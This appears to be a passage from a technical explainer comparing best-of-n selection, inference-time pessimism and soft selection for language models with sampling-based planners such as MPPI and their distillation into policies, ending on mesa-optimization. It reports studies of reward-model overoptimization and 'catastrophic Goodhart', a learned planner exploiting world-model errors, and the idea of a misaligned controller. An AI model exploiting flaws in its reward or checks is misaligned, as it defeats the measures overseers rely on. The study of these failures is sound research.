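The experiments used school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a multiple-choice test (MMLU), and competition mathematics (MATH). The language model was Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the language model alone:

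| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-*n* | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-*n* | MMLU: pessimism | MATH: best-of-*n* | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism has the higher average in most of these comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest difference is for OASST, the smallest reward model, on GSM8K, where best-of-*n* made the answers worse than no selection. The comparisons also favour pessimism because the researchers used the best λ they found but kept *n* fixed at a value that can be far too large for best-of-*n*. Since these answers are either right or wrong, the theory predicts little advantage over best-of-*n* with a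 well-chosen *n*.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft best-of-n* gives best-of-*n* a temperature like MPPI's. It draws one answer at random using the exponential weights from the five-answer example, which are MPPI's weights with the predicted reward in place of the negative cost. Aminian and colleagues write β for 1/λ, so their formulas approach best-of-*n* as β grows.

Soft best-of-*n* returns one of the sampled answers instead of an average, so it avoids MPPI's problem with the pillar.

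The temperature limits how far a larger batch can move the distribution. If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the KL divergence from the language model is at most

$$\ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R/\lambda}}.$$

For *R* = 1 and λ = 0.5, this is 1.98 nats with 300 answers and never exceeds 2 nats however many answers are sampled, while best-of-*n* has no such limit.

If the reward model is accurate, hard selection is better because softening only reduces the reward. For a flawed reward model, Aminian and colleagues compare upper limits on the loss. The limit for hard selection depends on the largest error the reward model makes on any answer. The limit for soft selection instead uses an average that gives less weight to extreme errors, but it adds λ ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the probability that the language model produces a truly best answer. With λ = 0.1 and *w* = 10%, the added term is 0.23. Soft selection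 therefore has the smaller upper limit when the reward model makes a few very large errors and the best answers are not too rare, though this does not prove that its actual loss is smaller.

The paper's experiment was consistent with this. It used a language model with 1 billion parameters, prompts designed to expose safety problems, and another language model as the judge of true quality. With a weak reward model, the quality of best-of-*n* answers fell at large *n*, and a higher temperature reduced the fall.

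Their guarantee for best-of-*n* does not get worse as *n* grows, while the √(*n*ε²) term increases with *n*, because the two results measure error differently. If the reward model is never wrong by much on any answer, a larger *n* does little harm. But a small average error still allows a large error on a rare answer, and a larger *n* makes the batch more likely to contain such an answer.

### Adapting to each prompt

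Exponential weights put more emphasis on rare high scores than the linear weights of inference-time pessimism do. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the better choice depends on the prompt. It favours exponential weights when high scores are very rare, because the more cautious linear weights would hardly use the few good answers. It favours linear weights when many answers score close to the maximum, because strong selection among them is likely to exploit errors in the score.

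To tell these cases apart, the method scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and examines the gaps between the top scores and 1. It assumes that the probability of a gap smaller than *u* is roughly *u*^(1/κ). With κ = 0.5, one answer in a hundred scores above 0.9, while with κ = 2, about a third do. The method estimates κ from the highest scores in the batch and sets

$$\alpha=1+\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\kappa_0},\qquad w=\Big(1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r}{\lambda}\Big)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

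where κ₀ is typically the median κ over all prompts. As α approaches 1 the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear.

Hsu and colleagues tested batches of up to 1,024 answers on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three language models, and on a set of general instructions. As *n* grew, hard and soft best-of-*n* tended to raise the predicted reward while the true reward fell. Inference-time pessimism avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than pessimism without the later decline.

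The theory is less convincing than these results because its linear weights, 1 + *r̂*/λ, leave out the threshold *c*. In the five-answer example, these weights would give the top answer a probability of only 38%, against 67% with the threshold, so the analysis makes pessimism look more conservative than it has to be. The distribution of scores also does not show whether the scores are right, since many answers may score near the maximum simply because the prompt is easy. Hsu and colleagues add that their estimate of κ is noisy for batches of fewer than 50 answers and that the formula for α is a rule of thumb.

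### Heavy-tailed errors and KL limits

Hsu and colleagues call bounded rewards *heavy-tailed* when many answers score near the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term in its usual sense, for a distribution in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed in this sense, a limit on KL divergence gives almost no protection.

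For example, suppose the probability of a score above *t* is 1/*t*², and that very high scores are always errors. A policy could raise the probability of a score above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 and leave everything else nearly unchanged. This adds about 20 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The true quality of nearly all answers stays the same, so the policy is hardly better than the language model. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

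High scores require much more divergence when the score distribution has a light tail. If the probability of a score above *t* were e^(−*t*), raising the average score by 20 would require a divergence of at least 17 nats.

The policy in the example made some answers 100,000 times as likely, which a limit on the density ratio would have prevented. Best-of-*n* has such a limit, but a large *n* can still erase the improvement in quality. If one answer in a thousand is flawed, as in the earlier example with plans, but the flawed answers are of average quality rather than harmful, best-of-100 chooses answers that average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. This falls to 1.2 for best-of-1,000 and to zero for best-of-10,000.

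Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for a rule that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold, which is close to what a quantilizer does. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted answers returns to the baseline as the threshold rises. Independent errors can therefore make the true reward fall if their tail is heavier than in the cases Gao and colleagues considered. If independent errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

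Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, using a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, a very small gain for 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but they cover only two fairly small models, and in practice errors probably depend on quality. A reward with a fixed maximum rules out catastrophic Goodhart, though not the ordinary overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

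## Training a policy to imitate the planner

A sampling-based planner repeats its search at every control step, and best-of-*n* draws a new batch for every prompt. *Distillation* means training a neural network to reproduce the results, so that the controller no longer has to search for them. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the basic procedure for model predictive control:

1. Run the planner in advance, from many states.
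2. Record each state and the action that the planner chose there.
3. Train a network to output the recorded action when given the state.
4. Use the network as the controller.

A policy trained to imitate a planner is often much faster than the planner and takes the same amount of time at every step. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, distilled an MPPI planner into a network that needs about 0.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 26 milliseconds for the planner.

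Small errors by the network can have large effects. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and each mistake takes the machine into states that the planner always avoided. The network has no training examples for those states, so assume it never recovers. In a run of 100 steps, the machine then spends an average of 37 steps off course, compared with one if it recovered immediately. This problem is called *covariate shift*. A common remedy, described in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026), is to let the network control the machine, compute the planner's action for every state it visits, add these examples to the training data and retrain.

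Imitation can also fail by averaging the planner's actions. If the planner passes the pillar from the earlier example on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a network that minimizes squared error will steer straight at it. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) trains one network to predict the planner's optimal cost from each state, then uses those predictions to train a policy that minimizes the planner's objective instead of matching its actions. The optimal cost is the same on either side of the pillar, so averaging doesn't distort it.

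### Four things to learn from a planner

A network can also take over part of the planner's work and leave the rest of the search in place.

| What the network learns | What runs at each control step |
|---|---|
| The planner's action | One pass through the network |
| The planner's update rule | A smaller search, in which the network revises the plan |
| The cost beyond the horizon | A search that adds the network's estimate to the end of each rollout |
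| Promising actions | A search that draws some of its candidates from the network |

When Sacks and Boots trained the update network described earlier, plain imitation of the larger MPPI search worked poorly because of covariate shift, so they used 20 rounds of the remedy above. With 16 samples, a simulated arm reached its target in 63% of 30 trials under ordinary MPPI and in all 30 under the learned update. With eight samples, the success rates were 20% for ordinary MPPI and 80% for the learned update. After they added obstacles, the rates with 16 samples were 7% and 47%, respectively. With obstacles and 512 samples, both methods reached 80%, the highest rate possible because some of the random scenes had no solution.

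In *Soft MPCritic*, Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2026) train a value function on MPPI's estimates to learn the cost beyond the horizon. For each recorded step, the training target is the observed cost plus the discounted cost that MPPI predicts from the next state. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor flying laps around obstacles. With a horizon of 20 steps, ordinary MPPI could not complete laps reliably even with a perfect model, but MPPI with the value function could do so using an ensemble of learned models.

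Every training target requires another MPPI search, so Banker and colleagues store plans with the data and start each new search from a stored plan. On a balancing task, this let them compute targets with 60 samples instead of the 600 used for control. Without stored plans, they needed several rounds of sampling per target to get similar results, and three to five rounds cut the training speed from 124 steps per second to between 40 and 61.

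TD-MPC2, a widely used method that Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2024, draws some of its candidates from a policy. Its planner is a version of MPPI that also refits the spread of the noise to the best candidates, as CEM does. Most candidates are still random, so the planner can use those instead when the policy's proposals score badly. BMPC, a successor, draws 24 of its 512 candidates from the policy. *Fast World Planner* (2026) instead trains a policy to propose whole sequences of actions. This policy can represent several distinct alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on either side.

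### Data from the planner, values for the policy

TD-MPC2 does not train its policy to imitate the planner. The policy learns to choose actions with a high estimated return *Q*, while the planner controls the robot and collects the data. This creates a mismatch. For a recorded step with reward *r* that ends in state *s*′, the training target for *Q* is

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big),$$

where π(*s*′) is the policy's action in *s*′ and γ is the discount factor. The planner usually did something else in *s*′, so the data may contain nothing about the outcome of π(*s*′).

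If *Q* is too high for that action, the policy learns to prefer it. An agent that followed the policy would soon try the action and find out it was overrated. But the planner looks several steps ahead and may never try it, so nothing corrects the error. The error also spreads to earlier states through the training targets. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 1 in every update eventually adds up to 100.

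Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured how far TD-MPC2 overestimated its policy's return. The error was 15% for a hopping robot with four action dimensions and 231% for a trotting dog with 36. On two tasks for a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, it was 746% and 2,159%. Their remedy is to train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+\beta\log\mu(a|s)\big],$$

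where μ is the planner's action distribution, stored with the data. The α term keeps the policy's actions varied, and the β term penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take. This more than doubled the average return on the humanoid tasks but raised it only slightly on seven tasks with simpler robots. On the two tasks where they tried it, a policy that only cloned the planner did nearly as well.

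Later methods try to preserve some exploration. *GEM-MPC* (2026) supplies MPPI with proposals from two policies, one that clones the planner and one that explores around it. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) keeps Lin and colleagues' constraint but changes the training target for *Q* and the value MPPI adds at the end of each rollout.

Removing the planner from training doesn't solve the problem. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning greatly underestimated the returns of a much stronger policy, apparently because its training data contained no actions that good. Training with MPPI partly corrected the underestimate.

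### Planning again from old data

Stored planner actions become outdated as the model improves. BMPC therefore replans from stored states with the current model and trains its policy to match the new plans. The robot never executes these plans, so Evers and colleagues added the uncertainty penalty described earlier.

The new method also cut the budget for this replanning from 512 candidates and 64 elites to 64 candidates and eight elites. Performance rose slightly on humanoid tasks and fell slightly on others. It probably changed little because the elite fraction stayed at one eighth. Smaller batches make each plan noisier without making selection much weaker, and a network trained on many noisy plans averages out some of the noise. The savings roughly offset the larger ensemble's extra computation. Training took 47 minutes per 100,000 steps, compared with 45 for BMPC. With all its changes,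 the new method matched BMPC's final overall performance with 57% fewer environment steps.

### Small networks against large searches

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (*Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, 2026) replaced CEM with a network trained on demonstrations rather than CEM's plans. The network, an *inverse-dynamics* model, takes the current state, the goal and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. For each training example, they took two states from the same demonstration, treated the later one as the goal, and trained the network to output the action that followed the earlier one.

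They compared it with CEM on the world model of Maes and colleagues. They tried the standard setting of 9,000 simulated plans per search and 12 others, ranging from 60 to 30,000.

| Task | Inverse-dynamics network | Standard CEM | Best of 12 CEM settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Push-T | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| Cube | 99% | 67% | 68% |
| Reacher | 100% | 70% | 76% |

The network beat every CEM setting on three tasks. On Push-T, the best CEM setting beat the network but took 35 times as long. The network was more than 100 times faster per decision than standard CEM.

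The network also had more feedback than CEM, so these results do not show that searching was useless. In a 50-step trial, the network observed the state before every action, whereas CEM observed it only twice. Frequent correction probably explains how the network reached every goal on Two-Room despite predicting only 20% of the variation in the recorded actions. On Push-T, where contact with the block makes long sequences harder, its success rate fell from 94% for goals five steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away.

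Sommer and Schilling compared several learned planners with large searches. They trained the update network of their own planner, RP1, by passing gradients through the world model so that its updates would lower the predicted cost of the final plan, rather than by imitating an existing planner. The table shows results for two tasks other than the navigation tasks covered earlier. For the first three planners, it gives the result from the better of two cost functions.

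| Planner | Simulated plans per decision | Reacher, tight tolerance | Cube, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 9,000 | 80% | 80% |
| MPPI | 9,000 | 70% | 67% |
| Adam (gradient-based) | 3,000 | 72% | 77% |
| Update that imitates MPPI | 256 | 47% | 64% |
| DMPO | 256 | 21% | 66% |
| RP1 | 9 | 95% | 93% |

A robot that does nothing solves 56% of these cube tasks, and the update trained to imitate MPPI solved only eight percentage points more. RP1 did far better, which suggests that training an update on its results can work better than training it to copy another planner. But RP1 needs retraining for every new world model and goal distance. Although it simulates a thousand times fewer plans than CEM, it makes a single decision only 13 times faster, because a graphics processor can run CEM's candidates in parallel.

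### Distilling best-of-n

BOND, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, also trains a language model to imitate best-of-*n*, so that a single answer follows the distribution that best-of-*n* would produce. As before, that distribution makes an answer *n*(1−*t*)^(*n*−1) times as likely as under the original model, where *t* is the share of answers that score at least as well. This is the tilted distribution from MPPI, with ln(1−*t*) as the reward and a temperature of 1/(*n*−1). Imitating best-of-16 therefore amounts to maximizing this reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/15. The reward depends only on how the answers rank, so the margin by which an answer wins has no effect.

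Repeating the process compounds the selection. If the imitation is perfect, the best of *n* answers from the new model has the same distribution as the best of *n*² from the original. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are thus equivalent to best-of-1,024, even though no round compares more than two answers. This depends on the copy keeping the exact distribution, which CEM's refitted Gaussian does not keep. The upper limit on the density ratio would also rise, from 2 after one round to 1,024 after ten.

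### Copied mistakes

A policy that imitates a planner also copies actions that the planner chose because of errors in its model. If the cart's planner spins the wheels with the same push of 2 for 50 steps, the training data contain that push 50 times. The policy learns to make that push without using the faulty model. Correcting the model later would help the planner at once, but the policy would keep spinning the wheels until someone retrained it.

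The same is true of answers. If best-of-100 sampling chooses a flawed answer 10% of the time, a model that imitates it perfectly also gives flawed answers 10% of the time, but generates only one answer per question instead of 100.

The network is less likely to learn the planner's random errors than its systematic ones, because it may average out errors that go in different directions in similar states. Discarding failed runs before training removes some systematic errors, but it cannot filter plans that were computed only as training targets and never executed.

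Sommer and Schilling found that RP1, which was trained entirely inside the world model, exploited the model's errors. On the cube task, the model sometimes predicted that a grasp would pick up the cube even though it missed. They ran the planner, added its failures to the world model's training data, and retrained both. Success rose from 93% to 95% with one world model and, after a second round, from 85% to 93% with the other. The inverse-dynamics network of Nguyen and colleagues avoids this kind of error because it learns from actions that really led to the later state and never uses the model's predictions. It can still copy the demonstrators' poor choices.

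### Where the optimization takes place

A distilled policy can reach the same goals as the planner without searching, so it may not count as an optimizer. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer because it runs no search, even though people optimized its shape to keep water in the bottle.

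MPPI and CEM clearly meet this definition. A small network that turns a state into an action in one pass very probably does not, since it has no list of candidates and no explicit cost. The planner searched before the network was put to use, and the network's weights store the results. However, a network trained by imitation may still search. Sommer and Schilling cite research showing that planning can emerge inside networks trained by reinforcement learning, so settling the question for a large network would require examining its internal computation.

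Changing the cost is a test that doesn't require such an examination. Suppose the cart's target moves from 4 m to −4 m. The four plans from the first example now cost 21, 23, 16 and 11, so the planner switches from plan B to plan D and pushes −1 instead of +2. A policy that copied the planner for the old target still pushes +2. A policy that takes the goal as an input, like the inverse-dynamics network, can adapt to a new target, but not to a new kind of cost, such as a penalty for noise.

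Planners with learned parts can also fail this test. BMPC plans three steps ahead and uses a value function to estimate the rewards after that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first three steps carry only 3% of the total weight. If the designer changes the reward but not the value function, the planner will still search mostly for plans that were good under the old reward.

Another test is whether the policy still reaches the goal from new states. Goh and colleagues compared their distilled policy with its MPPI planner on 103 simulated tasks, and repeated the comparison on 102 of them with noise, pushes and altered gravity:

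| Benchmark | Planner | Distilled policy | Planner, disturbed | Distilled policy, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (return) | 820 | 623 | 616 | 405 |
| Meta-World (success) | 84% | 87% | 51% | 47% |
| MyoSuite (success) | 40% | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| ManiSkill2 (success) | 65% | 19% | 66% | 17% |

The disturbances reduced the policy's return on DMControl by 35%, compared with 25% for the planner. On Meta-World, they reduced the policy's success rate by 46% and the planner's by 39%. The policy therefore handles new states less well than the planner, but it often still succeeds. On ManiSkill2, the policy imitated the planner poorly even without disturbances, though results varied widely between tasks.

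Goh and colleagues combine the policy and the planner by running the planner only when a state is far from those the policy normally visits. At one setting, the combined controller planned in 18% of steps on DMControl, reached a return of 785, and ran about four times as fast as the full planner. Planning at every fifth step, regardless of the state, took the same time but reached a return of only 743. With disturbances, the combined controller planned in 45% of steps.

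*Selection vs Control* argues that restricting the word "optimizer" to systems that search leaves out powerful controllers. Demski compares a living plant to a very complex thermostat. The plant has no apparent internal representation of a goal, yet it achieves complicated things in a complicated environment. On this view, a distilled policy that brings a robot back to its path after a push is optimizing, even if it never compares two options. Demski adds that such a controller could be severely misaligned, steering towards something its designers did not want, though not through explicitly planned deception.

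The amount of selection behind an action also depends on the stage at which it is measured. A policy that perfectly copies the cart's planner makes the same push without choosing among candidates, so counting only the selection that happens when the policy runs would give zero bits instead of the planner's 2. The push is still as unlikely under the original random plans as it was when the planner chose it, so measuring against those plans still gives 2 bits.
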